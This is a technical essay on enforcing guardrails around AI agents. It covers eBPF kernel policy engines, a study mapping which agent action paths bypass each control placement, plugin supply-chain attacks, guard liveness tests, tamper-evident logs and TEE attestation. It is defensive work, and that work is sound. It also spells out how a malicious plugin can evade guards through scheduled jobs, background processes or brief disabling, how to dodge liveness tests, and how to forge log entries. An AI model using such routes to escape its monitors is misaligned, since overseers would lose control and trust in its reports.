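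eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel after a verifier checks that they will finish and use memory safely. An eBPF program can deny an operation before it happens if it is attached to a security-module hook. A tracepoint only reports events, so a program attached there can record the event or kill the process, but by then the data may already have left.

A check on a destination has to avoid the problem that `valueOf` caused in JavaScript, where the guard and the bank's library read different amounts. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that sends some system calls to a separate supervisor process for a decision. The supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. If it only approved the call, the kernel would read the address from the program's memory again, and another thread could have replaced it after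 the check.

The rules also have to be in place before the plugin runs. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) starts the agent as a blocked process, installs its policy, reads the policy back from the kernel, and only then lets the process continue. If any step fails, the process stays blocked. The JavaScript guard also had to load before the plugin, but with *ContractWarden*, later code in the harness can't undo the policy unless it has administrator rights or breaks into the kernel.

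A plugin could also open a connection while that is still allowed, then read a private file. ContractWarden handles this by checking network access when a program creates a socket, when it connects, and each time it sends data.

### A connection, not a payment

If `pay` and the bank key were still in the harness, payments of 80 and 8,000 euros would produce much the same system calls, to connect to the bank and send a short encrypted message, so no kernel hook could enforce the limit of 100. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for checking agents' actions, concludes that kernel checks are good at enforcing outright prohibitions but can't determine whether to allow an action when that depends on the user's request or on earlier steps. It recommends them as a backstop for checks that have this context.

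Some systems recover part of the meaning by inspecting traffic. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a monitoring tool that intercepts an agent's encrypted traffic and records its system calls, so an operator can compare the agent's apparent intent with its effects. Sandlock can redirect web requests to a local proxy that checks the method, host and path. For encrypted requests, this works only if the program trusts a certificate that the sandbox issues. The proxy's rules still don't cover an amount inside the message.

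The kernel also can't distinguish the plugin from the guard when both run in one process. ContractWarden keeps a single security state for all threads of a process. Suppose the owner marks an invoice as `no_egress`, which lets a process read the file but then cuts that process off from the network. If the currency plugin opens the invoice, the whole harness loses its connection, including `pay` and the link to the model. But when the plugin replaces the list search that `limit` uses, no hook runs, because the plugin only changes memory it already shares with the guard and makes no system call.

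*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes combining the two kinds of check. A first stage examines a tool call, including where its input came from, and lists the system calls to permit. An eBPF program then enforces that list on the tool's process and any processes it starts. This would suit a currency plugin in its own process, which could run without network access. A plugin inside the harness, however, would be allowed every system call the harness needs. And if the first stage permits system calls it shouldn't, the eBPF program will allow them too.

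### ActPlane's rules and labels

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built *ActPlane*, a policy engine for agents that runs on eBPF. They first studied the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software repositories. These files contained 1,361 policies, such as "run tests before committing". By their count, 29% of the policies depended on a single event that the operating system can observe, such as running one command, and 16% depended on the order of several events or the flow of data between them. ActPlane targets these two groups, which total 607 policies. The others concerned the contents of files or the model's reasoning and style.

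An ActPlane rule names a source, an operation, an effect and a reason. A rule for the payment assistant could look like this, with made-up names for the program and the addresses:

```
source HARNESS = exec "harness"

rule payments-through-gateway:
  block connect endpoint "*"
    if HARNESS
    unless target "payment-gateway:8443"
  because "Only the payment gateway may be contacted."
```

The first line labels any process that runs the harness program. The rule then blocks processes with that label from connecting to anything except the payment gateway. Besides `block`, a rule can use `kill`, which ends the process after the operation, or `notify`, which only sends a message to the agent. Conditions can refer to earlier events, so a rule for committing code can, for example, require that the tests have passed since the last change to a source file.

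Labels let the rule follow indirect routes. ActPlane stores the labels of each process, file and network endpoint as a row of 64 bits and combines them with a bitwise OR:

L(child) ← L(child) OR L(parent), when a process starts another

L(file) ← L(file) OR L(process), when a process writes a file

L(process) ← L(process) OR L(file), when a process reads a file

If the currency plugin starts a shell script that contacts the bank, the script inherits the `HARNESS` label and the rule still applies. A process that reads a file of secrets acquires that file's label, and another rule can then block it from connecting to outside servers.

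Labels normally only accumulate, so over a long session a process can end up with many restrictions it doesn't need. Zheng and colleagues suggest clearing them by starting a fresh subprocess. That is hard to reconcile with the rule that labels are supposed to pass to every new process. An owner would also want to know who may start such a subprocess.

ActPlane also seals the policy, so an agent cannot change the rules that a privileged process loads before the agent starts. The agent can add rules for itself and the processes it starts, but a checker in the kernel rejects any change that would weaken an inherited rule. Zheng and colleagues leave the policy compiler out of the trusted computing base, arguing that a bug in it could weaken only the agent's own rules. That seems too generous. The compiler also translates the privileged process's rules, so if it mistranslated a payment rule, the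 error would be sealed into the policy.

### What the ActPlane tests measured

For the main test, Zheng and colleagues chose 38 rules from the repositories and had a coding agent write five sequences of actions for each. Two obeyed the rule, and three broke it through a direct tool call, a script, or an auxiliary file that looked harmless. The researchers replayed all 190 sequences, let an agent respond to any feedback, and used a language model to judge the outcomes.

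ActPlane produced the right outcome in 75.8% of cases, compared with 45.3% to 48.9% for three systems that check prompts or tool calls. Most of the difference came from scripts and auxiliary files. Those three systems caught almost none of the violations in auxiliary files, because the forbidden operation happened in a subprocess after the tool call had passed their checks.

Much of this score depends on the agent's cooperation. Without explanations, ActPlane still detected 75.4% of the violations, against 77.2% with them, but the share of correct outcomes fell to 53.7% because the agent often received only a bare error and didn't correct its behavior. Explanations won't stop a malicious plugin, so the detection rate matters more here, though even that rate is generous because it counts a visible warning as a success. The rate rose to 94.7% after one revision of the rules, but this was measured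 on the same sequences whose failures had guided the revision.

A second test used 361 tasks from a safety benchmark for workplace assistants. Without enforcement, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%, using policies a model wrote from the task descriptions alone. Some of the remaining 28 involved harmful messages or file contents, which ActPlane isn't designed to judge. In others, the agent uploaded a file to a service or changed a record in its database, and ActPlane had a suitable rule but no hook on that route. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

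#### Two sets of overhead figures

According to Zheng and colleagues, ActPlane with 32 rules slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% and a Linux kernel build by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%. No rule took effect during these measurements.

Cui and colleagues tested a fixed version of ActPlane against their own system, ContractWarden, and measured far higher overhead for ActPlane, 33% to 61% in a virtual machine and 137% to 179% on a physical one. The results are compatible because their test programs did little except open and read files, while an agent spends most of its time waiting for a model. In Zheng and colleagues' own timings, one rule more than doubled the time to open a file, from 0.58 to 1.24 microseconds. ContractWarden was faster than ActPlane on Cui and colleagues' programs but still added 36% to 62% on the physical machine.

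ActPlane's coverage in the same comparison is more worrying, because it fully passed only 9 of 19 security tests. It had no check on sending data over an existing connection, and when it blocked the creation of a file, it could leave an empty file behind. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the tests suit ContractWarden, which passed them all, and that they ran each one only once on ActPlane. The missing check on sending still matters for the payment rule, because a connection that the harness opened before the rule applied could remain usable.

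### guardscope's paths and placements

These tests measure how well a control handles particular rules. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) instead asked which of an agent's actions reach a control. They listed 15 paths by which an agent can cause an effect and eight options for placing a control, including having none. For each combination of path and placement, they worked out whether the action would cross the control's enforcement point.

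| Placement | What it can inspect | Paths it always checks |
|---|---|---|
| No control | Nothing | 0 |
| Plain gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | Contents and metadata of tool requests | 1 |
| The same gateway, with a network filter that blocks direct connections | The same | 1, and the filter blocks another |
| The filtered gateway, with local tool servers also routed through it | The same | 3, and the filter blocks another |
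| The harness's own permission system | Tool name, arguments and session | 5 |
| Harness permissions plus a gateway | The same, plus the tool requests | 5 |
| Policy engine inside the harness process | Argument values | 5 |
| Kernel | File paths, network addresses and process history | 13 |

A tool server is a separate program that offers tools to the harness over a network or through a local channel. The next table gives the derived results for each path. "Blocked" means the network filter stops the action without a policy decision, and "depends" means the result varies with how the operator connects the parts. The gateway column covers the filtered gateway that also handles local tool servers. The policy engine has the same results as harness permissions alone, and so does the combination of harness permissions and a gateway.

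| Path | Plain gateway | Gateway for all tool servers | Harness permissions | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool in the harness process with effects only in memory | No | No | Yes | No |
| File or socket operation by the harness process itself | No | No | No | Yes |
| Subprocess that ends with the tool call | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Direct network connection | No | Blocked | No | Yes |
| Request to a local helper program | No | No | No | Yes |
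| Tool server over HTTP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool server over standard input and output | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool server over another local channel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool whose own code calls a tool server | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Delegation to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Job for a scheduler or background service | No | No | No | Depends |
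| Background process that outlives the tool call | No | No | No | Yes |
| Effect of model output without a tool call | No | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request to a tool server other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | No | No | No | Yes |

Five paths bypass a guardrail placed anywhere below the kernel: the harness's own file and socket operations, local helpers, scheduled jobs, lasting background processes, and requests back from tool servers. The currency plugin could use most of them, for instance by reading the owner's invoices from inside the harness process or scheduling a job to run at midnight. The categories overlap somewhat, since a socket the plugin opens itself fits both the second and the fourth.

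A control in the kernel could check at most the 13 paths in the kernel column. "Yes" means only that the action crosses an enforcement point. For a call to a tool server, the kernel might check whether the process is allowed to write to a particular socket, while the harness can check the tool's name and arguments.

Toyoda and colleagues also classified existing products by placement. Gateways were the largest group, and ActPlane was the only system they found that enforces policies in the kernel through eBPF.

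### Replaying actions against kernel records

To test the derived results, Toyoda and colleagues ran real controls with Pi. They used a module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit for most of the gateway placements and ActPlane in the kernel. A test program, with no language model involved, fed the harness the same 15 actions each time, so differences between runs couldn't come from a model's choices. Seven actions were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started processes, used the network directly or accessed credentials.

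Before each run, the test program issued an action that the policy had to deny and continued only after the control had refused it. A separate eBPF sensor, Tracee, recorded what happened in the kernel, and the test program then compared these records with the control's log. An action that took effect without a decision in the log counted as bypassed, and a denial counted only if the kernel records confirmed that the action hadn't happened. A control therefore couldn't improve its score by logging decisions it hadn't enforced.

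The plain gateway checked only the HTTP tool calls. The network filter also stopped both direct network actions. Harness permissions with a gateway checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any policy decision.

ActPlane's results were nearly the reverse. It checked and allowed six actions, and it checked and denied an attempt to start a subprocess. The other eight actions bypassed it: all seven tool calls and one message sent over UDP, a network protocol that doesn't need a connection. Enforcement in the kernel could in principle cover all eight, but ActPlane had no hooks for them.

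ActPlane ran in tracepoint mode, so its one denial consisted of killing a process as it started. The run therefore gives little evidence about the security-module hooks, which can refuse an operation before it happens. ActPlane's eBPF programs also failed to load on two other kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried. An owner who relies on a kernel control has to check that it still works after every system update.

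The 15 actions test only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, tool calls over standard input and output, operations by the harness process itself, and direct network connections. The results for the other 11 paths, including every "depends", are based on reasoning alone. Toyoda and colleagues drew up the list of paths in discussion with two AI models, and there is no proof that it is complete.

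guardscope also measures coverage only. A control that checks a payment of 8,000 euros and allows it gets full credit. None of the actions tries to tamper with a control, so the five paths for harness permissions assume that no plugin has replaced the permission code.

### Combining placements

A combination of controls checks only the paths that at least one of them checks. No placement below the kernel checks any of the five escaping paths, so no combination of these placements does either. Adding a gateway to harness permissions lets the operator compare the tool call in the harness with the request that reaches the tool server. This gives useful information about a call that was already checked, but the midnight job still goes through neither control.

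Toyoda and colleagues go further and say that composition adds no coverage. This is true of the five paths but too strong as a general rule, because a network filter combined with harness permissions stops direct connections and checks subprocesses, and neither control does both alone. Their table also says that a plain gateway's coverage of a tool that calls a tool server, and of other requests to a tool server, depends on the deployment, but lists both as "no" when harness permissions are added. This is odd, because a second control can't remove the first one's coverage.

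Kernel checks and harness checks complement each other. Harness permissions check the one path that a kernel control can't check at all, a tool with effects only in memory. In the measured runs, harness permissions checked the seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions. Together they would have checked 14 of the 15 and missed only the UDP message, though nobody has reported a run with both.

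### One way out for the payment assistant

A kernel rule alone would have to let the harness contact the bank, which would let the plugin contact it too. Running a payment gateway in a separate process doesn't by itself protect the owner's invoices. The owner can solve both problems by combining the two, with a kernel rule that blocks all network traffic from the plugin's process except to the gateway.

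1. A launcher creates the harness process without administrator rights and holds it before any plugin loads.
2. It installs a rule that allows this process, and everything it starts, to reach only the payment gateway's address and port.
3. It tries to reach the bank from inside the restricted environment and stops if the attempt succeeds.
4. It lets the harness start and load its plugins.

If the currency plugin now tries to open its own connection to the bank, the kernel blocks it, whether the attempt comes from JavaScript, machine code or a new subprocess. The kernel lets payment requests through to the gateway, where the payment process reads the amount and applies the limit.

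The choice of mechanism matters in step 2. According to Wang and Zheng, Landlock's network rules cover TCP ports but not addresses or UDP. If the gateway used port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, a Landlock rule for it would also allow connections to the bank on that port. In guardscope's test, ActPlane missed the UDP message, while the network filter stopped both direct network actions, apparently including the UDP message. The rule should also specify a fixed address, because looking up a host name needs network access too. Sandlock looks up each permitted name once, before the program starts, and keeps the result.

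Local routes need their own rules. If the plugin can submit a job to the system's scheduler, the job may run outside the restricted group of processes and contact anyone. A container service or another helper program on the same machine could also pass on the plugin's request. The owner therefore has to block access to these services and allow only the local channels that the harness uses.

The harness also has to contact its language model and fetch exchange rates. A small process outside the restriction can download the rates and write them to a file that the harness may only read. Access to the model is harder to arrange, because the owner must either add the provider's address as a second exception or send those requests through a relay. Wang and Zheng point out that an allowed address can still provide a route to an attacker, since a service there may forward data elsewhere. A relay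 that accepts only model requests and adds the provider's credential itself would reduce this risk, but a malicious plugin could still put invoice text into a prompt.

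## Controlling what loads and showing that the guard is active

A kernel rule limits what a malicious currency plugin can do once it runs. The owner can also try to keep such a plugin from loading, and can periodically test whether `limit` still denies what it should.

### Plugins as trusted code

OpenClaw's security policy includes plugins in the trusted computing base, so a valid vulnerability report has to show that someone crossed a boundary, such as by loading a plugin without authorisation. Under that policy, a plugin that deletes `limit` isn't exploiting a flaw, and the important decision is whether to install it.

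OpenClaw's March 2026 notice follows from this position and treats commands run by plugins as normal. But GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026) lists the notice as an ordinary command injection flaw, with a severity of 5.3 and a fix in version 2026.2.19. An owner could easily conclude that plugins can no longer run commands as of that version.

This position is honest, because code in the harness's process can defeat many seals, especially in Python. An owner who thinks the seals are secure may install a plugin they would otherwise have refused. The position also keeps the developers' work manageable, because they can concentrate on boundaries they can defend instead of fixing every new way for one plugin to interfere with another.

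Traefik's *When Every File is an Attack Vector* (2026) starts from much the same premise, that a compromised runtime also compromises every control inside it. Traefik, which sells gateways, concludes that enforcement has to move outside the runtime. OpenClaw leaves the owner to choose plugins carefully, and an owner can do that and also move enforcement outside the runtime.

Relying on the owner's choice is risky because few people can review what they install. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a tool server that came with 69 packages. *Plugin4Shell*, by the security company AIR, describes an earlier experiment in which AIR published a malicious skill and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. AIR sells its own marketplace for agent extensions, so it has a commercial interest in such figures, but they are consistent with people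 installing code they can't review. In security, "trusted" code is code that can do harm if it misbehaves, whether or not anyone has good reason to trust it.

Developers can also apply the position too broadly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that Pillar Security found a flaw in the coding agent OpenCode that let a malicious remote tool server run code on a Windows user's machine while OpenCode was logging in to it. OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, replied that malicious servers were outside its threat model. It fixed the flaw without publishing an advisory, so vulnerability scanners couldn't alert users to upgrade. The case for trusting plugins doesn't apply here, because a remote server has no code on the user's machine until it exploits a flaw.

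### What each loading control proves

If installation is the decision that matters, the owner needs evidence about what is being installed. The usual controls provide different kinds.

| Control | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | A particular key or release system produced the package | Whether the package is harmless |
| Pinned version, verified after download | The plugin's code is the code someone reviewed | Whether the review was any good, and whether the dependencies have changed |
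| Lock file with hashes | The dependencies haven't changed either | Whether some of them now have known flaws |
| Declared permissions | What the author says the plugin needs | What the plugin does, unless a sandbox enforces the list |
| Administrator-only setting | Ordinary users haven't turned the guard off in the settings | Whether code in the harness obeys the setting |
| Protected configuration file | The harness's account hasn't changed the file | Whether a plugin has changed the copy in memory |
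| Fixed load order | The guard ran before any plugin the harness loaded | Whether other code ran before the harness started |

### Signed malware from LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway through which programs can call many different language models. Attackers published malicious versions of it twice in 2026.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that in the March attack, two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. These versions searched the machine for passwords and keys and sent what they found to the attackers. LiteLLM believed that the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in its build system. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the build system always installed the newest Trivy without checking its version or hash, so it also installed a malicious release.

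LiteLLM then separated testing from publishing and began to sign its container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Dholakia wrote in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that users could now verify that the images "came from us".

On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's analysis of the cause. In May, someone at LiteLLM had put a master key in a public repository. The team noticed but never revoked the key, and in October an attacker used it to obtain an access token belonging to the organisation's owner. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to one device, but earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could publish. The attacker used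 one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

The signature correctly identified the pipeline, so checking it wouldn't have protected anyone, but comparing the package with its source might have. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the official source code for 1.107.0 on GitHub didn't contain the malware. In March, LiteLLM had used the same comparison to clear its earlier releases. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the build record for the container image named its source as `Berri-AI/litellm`, while the real project is `BerriAI/litellm`. An installer that required the exact repository name should have rejected the image.

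In November, LiteLLM stopped signing releases with a stored key. The change leaves attackers no signing key to steal, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the October release, because the attacker controlled the signing pipeline.

### Pins and Plugin4Shell

A pin records the exact version of a plugin that someone reviewed. Coding agents often pin plugins by commit identifier. A commit is a snapshot of the source code in the version-control system git. Git computes the identifier from the snapshot, so different code gets a different identifier.

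In September 2026, AIR reported that four coding agents didn't fully enforce such pins: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Each agent asked git for the pinned commit but never checked which commit it had received. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request lead to other code, and the pin would still look intact. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the replacement could reach an installed plugin without any action by its user. The repair is to check the result before running anything:

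```
files = checkout(repository, pin)
if commit_id(files) != pin: refuse()
```

The check has to be in the agent, because the agent resolves the pin on the user's machine. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. Microsoft had no fix for Copilot when AIR published its report. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub said its own site doesn't allow the names the attack depends on. AIR's researchers objected that Copilot also installs plugins from other sites. Google had deprecated Gemini CLI and didn't plan to fix it.

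The attack requires control of the plugin's repository, which may not be hard to get. In separate research, AIR counted 925 skills in use whose repositories somebody had taken over from the original maintainers, affecting 134,000 agents.

Even a correctly pinned server may load dependencies whose versions are not pinned. At the security company Corelight, the configuration of one tool server pinned it to an exact release. But the program that launched the server did not use the project's lock file, a list of every dependency with its hash, and fetched the dependencies again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. Help Net Security reports that the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although nobody had changed its configuration. Corelight reviewed 35 servers and found the same kind of problem in the recommended installation of 23.

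Corelight then installed five servers from lock files. The servers started 457 times in two weeks, and their package lists never changed. But 40 packages in one server were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those packages mattered for security.

An owner therefore needs to update, but not immediately. The malicious LiteLLM packages were on PyPI for about 40 minutes in March and 104 minutes in October. Waiting a few days before adopting any new release would have avoided both, but it also delays security fixes by a few days.

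### Declarations, settings and load order

A WebAssembly plugin can reach only what is on its import list. An ordinary in-process plugin's declared permissions only describe what its author expects it to do. With skills, even an honest description can be incomplete. Taneja and Weber recorded 144 commands that an agent ran while following the documentation of 39 skills. Only two appeared word for word in the documentation, and 34.7% belonged to a class of action that none of its code blocks contained. That 34.7% consisted entirely of generic shell commands, not more dangerous classes of action, so the gap between documentation and behavior was wide but fairly harmless in this sample.

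Some harnesses reserve certain settings for an administrator. In Codex, for example, an administrator can define hooks that individual developers can't switch off. This works well against a developer who wants to avoid a check, but less well against code inside the harness, because the harness still has to start the hook and act on its result.

The configuration file needs protection too. OpenClaw treats anyone who can edit its configuration as a trusted operator, but an agent with shell access under the owner's account can usually edit it too. If a different account owns the file and the harness can only read it, injected text can't lead the agent to raise the limit in it.

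The LiteLLM malware exploited a weakness in relying on load order in Python. Python runs certain start-up files in its package folders before the first line of any program. One of the March versions and the October version both installed such a file. Help Net Security notes that the October code therefore ran whenever Python started, even if the program never used LiteLLM. A harness that loads `limit` before its plugins would still have run the malware first. The owner can reduce this risk by installing plugins and their dependencies in an environment that the guard's process doesn't use.

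### Registry scans and run-time limits

ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills, runs three scanners on each skill, and a language model weighs their results. Taneja and Weber examined 66,192 skill versions and found 29,257 that passed all four stages. Their classifier flagged 705 of those for instructions that many organisations forbid, usually to download code and run it immediately. One publisher accounts for 506 of them. A manual check of 100 confirmed 92 detections and found no sign of malice in any of those 92. An ordinary installer can be harmless and still break a company's rules, so the registry wasn't necessarily wrong to pass these skills.

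Their gate applies those rules when the agent acts. It classifies each command and keeps a record of decisions for each kind of action on each resource. A person must approve an action until its record is good enough, and 13 of the 33 classes, including credential access and destructive commands, never become automatic. A bad registry verdict could also make the gate require approval for everything a skill does, though Taneja and Weber haven't tested this combination.

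By default, the gate stops asking after ten approvals in a row. Taneja and Weber themselves consider this too few. If an agent acts wrongly with probability ε each time, the chance of *N* clean runs is

(1 − ε)^*N*

An agent with an error rate of ε = 25.9% has a 5% chance of completing *N* = 10 runs without an error. Ten clean runs therefore can't rule out, at 95% confidence, an agent that errs a quarter of the time. Ruling out an error rate of 5% at the same confidence takes 59 clean runs. More runs can't solve a second problem, which is that every run in the record had a reviewer, but the gate uses that record to justify removing the reviewer.

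Taneja and Weber also concede that keeping an agent from disabling the gate would need operating-system protection that their product doesn't have.

### Installed but not enforcing

A guard can fail without an attacker. Microsoft describes a developer who adds the Agent Governance Toolkit to an agent but forgets to load the policy files. Without a policy, the toolkit allows every action. A payment of 8,000 euros would go through, and the dashboard would still show the agent as "governed".

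The toolkit denies an action if evaluating the policy causes an error, but having no policy isn't an error. Its strict mode is safer because it denies everything that no rule allows. Two commands, `agt audit` and `agt doctor`, check for permissive defaults and incomplete set-ups, and Microsoft is working on a warning at start-up. Until an owner has used one of these, having the toolkit installed doesn't show that the guard is active.

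### Requests that the guard must deny

The most direct test is to send the guard something it has to refuse. guardscope did this before each run. The payment assistant can do it at start-up and then at irregular intervals:

```
function test_guard(route):
    amount = random_between(101, 5000)
    reply = route.send("owner's savings account", amount)
    if reply != Denied: stop_all_payments()
```

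The test payment would go to the owner's own account, so no money is lost if the guard fails to block it. The test should use the same route as real payments and cover every route the harness has. It should also include a small payment that the guard must allow, because otherwise a guard that has crashed and denies everything would pass. `test_guard` and `stop_all_payments` should run in a separate process that the plugins can't reach.

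This test would catch the missing policy at once. It is much weaker against a plugin that removes the guard briefly. If the guard is off for a fraction *f* of the time, *n* tests at random moments all miss it with probability

(1 − *f*)^*n*

If the plugin switches the guard off for one minute a day and the owner runs 24 tests a day at random times, the owner still has a 61% chance of noticing nothing after a month. A plugin that can recognise the tests is even harder to catch. Random amounts help to disguise a test request, but if the recipient is always the savings account, the plugin can leave the guard in place for that account and remove it for all others.

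### Comparing two records

The owner can also compare the guard's log with the bank statement. Every payment on the statement should match an entry in which the guard allowed the same amount to the same recipient. A payment with no entry bypassed the guard. If the entry is for 80 euros but the payment was 8,000, that suggests something changed the amount after the guard checked it.

The guard's log isn't enough by itself. The Agent Governance Toolkit, for example, records what the agent attempted and whether the policy allowed it, but not what happened afterwards. A separate record of what happened has to come from somewhere the harness can't write to, such as the bank or, as in guardscope, a sensor in the kernel.

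This method can find a bypass that lasted less than a second, but only after the money has gone. It also misses failures that leave the log and the statement in agreement. If the toolkit has no policy, for example, its log shows that it allowed 8,000 euros and the statement shows a payment of 8,000 euros. A malicious plugin in the guard's process can also make the records match by writing a false entry.

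### Hash-chained logs

A hash chain makes it harder to alter entries afterwards. Each entry *eᵢ* gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

*hᵢ* = Hash(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*)

If someone changes the fifth entry, the fifth hash no longer matches, and correcting that hash breaks the sixth. But anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute every hash, so Taneja and Weber's gate also signs each entry with a key that the operator holds. The signature only helps if the plugins can't reach the key.

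Deleting the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. To detect this, the owner can send the latest hash to another machine every few minutes. Keeping copies of the log elsewhere also helps. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker used a third engineer's account to delete the records of the release, which left investigators with less evidence.

The chain protects only what the guard wrote. It has no entry for a payment that never reached the guard, and it can't reveal that an entry was false when written. Keeping the log also takes more resources than making the decisions. Each check added about 12 kilobytes to Taneja and Weber's store, and over the first 15,000 checks the speed fell from about 67 checks per second to under 20. The slowdown wouldn't matter for a payment assistant, but it might for a busy coding agent after some months.

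### Hardware attestation

Someone who uses an agent on another company's server can't run tests inside the server or read its files. Remote attestation can give them some evidence about the agent, using a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory that the processor isolates even from the operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the processor signs a report containing a measurement, which is a hash of the initial code and configuration. The user supplies a fresh random number for the report so that the server can't reuse an old report.

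*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to OpenClaw agents. The aim was to expose developers who claim to run a guard but don't.

1. The TEE loads a public program that contains the guard and records its measurement *m*.
2. The program then loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover.
3. The agent answers a request *x* under the guard's supervision and produces a response *r*.
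4. The TEE signs a document containing *m* and *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).
5. The user checks the signature, compares *m* with the value for the public source code, and recomputes *d*.

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of cheating. They changed a line of the guard's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100. The user's check detected the change every time.

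Running the guard and the agent in the TEE took 25% to 38% longer than running them normally. Producing the signed document took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The hourly price of the server rose 18.5-fold, from $0.0104 to $0.192, because the TEE needs to keep the guard's whole software environment in memory. That would be expensive for a household payment assistant, but perhaps not for a company whose customers ask for proof that the guard is active.

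The proof shows that the guard ran, not that the response is safe. One guard in the tests, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of unsafe content. A developer can also study the public guard and look for inputs that mislead it. If the measured program starts without a policy, the attestation will still be valid. The user would notice the missing policy only if the measurement covered the policy and the user knew what value to expect.

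A malicious plugin would change the guard while it was running, but none of the simulated attacks did this. The measurement describes the program as it was when it loaded, so it stays the same if a plugin later replaces the guard's handler. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to execute commands inside the TEE could bypass the guard and still obtain a valid proof. They suggest that the agent loaded in step 2 should contain only prompts and no executable code.

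A harness can't follow that advice if it loads plugins into the TEE, because plugins are executable code. It could include them in the measurement, but then every plugin update would change the value users have to expect, and a plugin that was malicious when measured would still be malicious. The separate payment process is a better candidate because it is short and loads no plugins, so its start-up measurement is more likely to describe what is still running when Ada gets her 40 euros.
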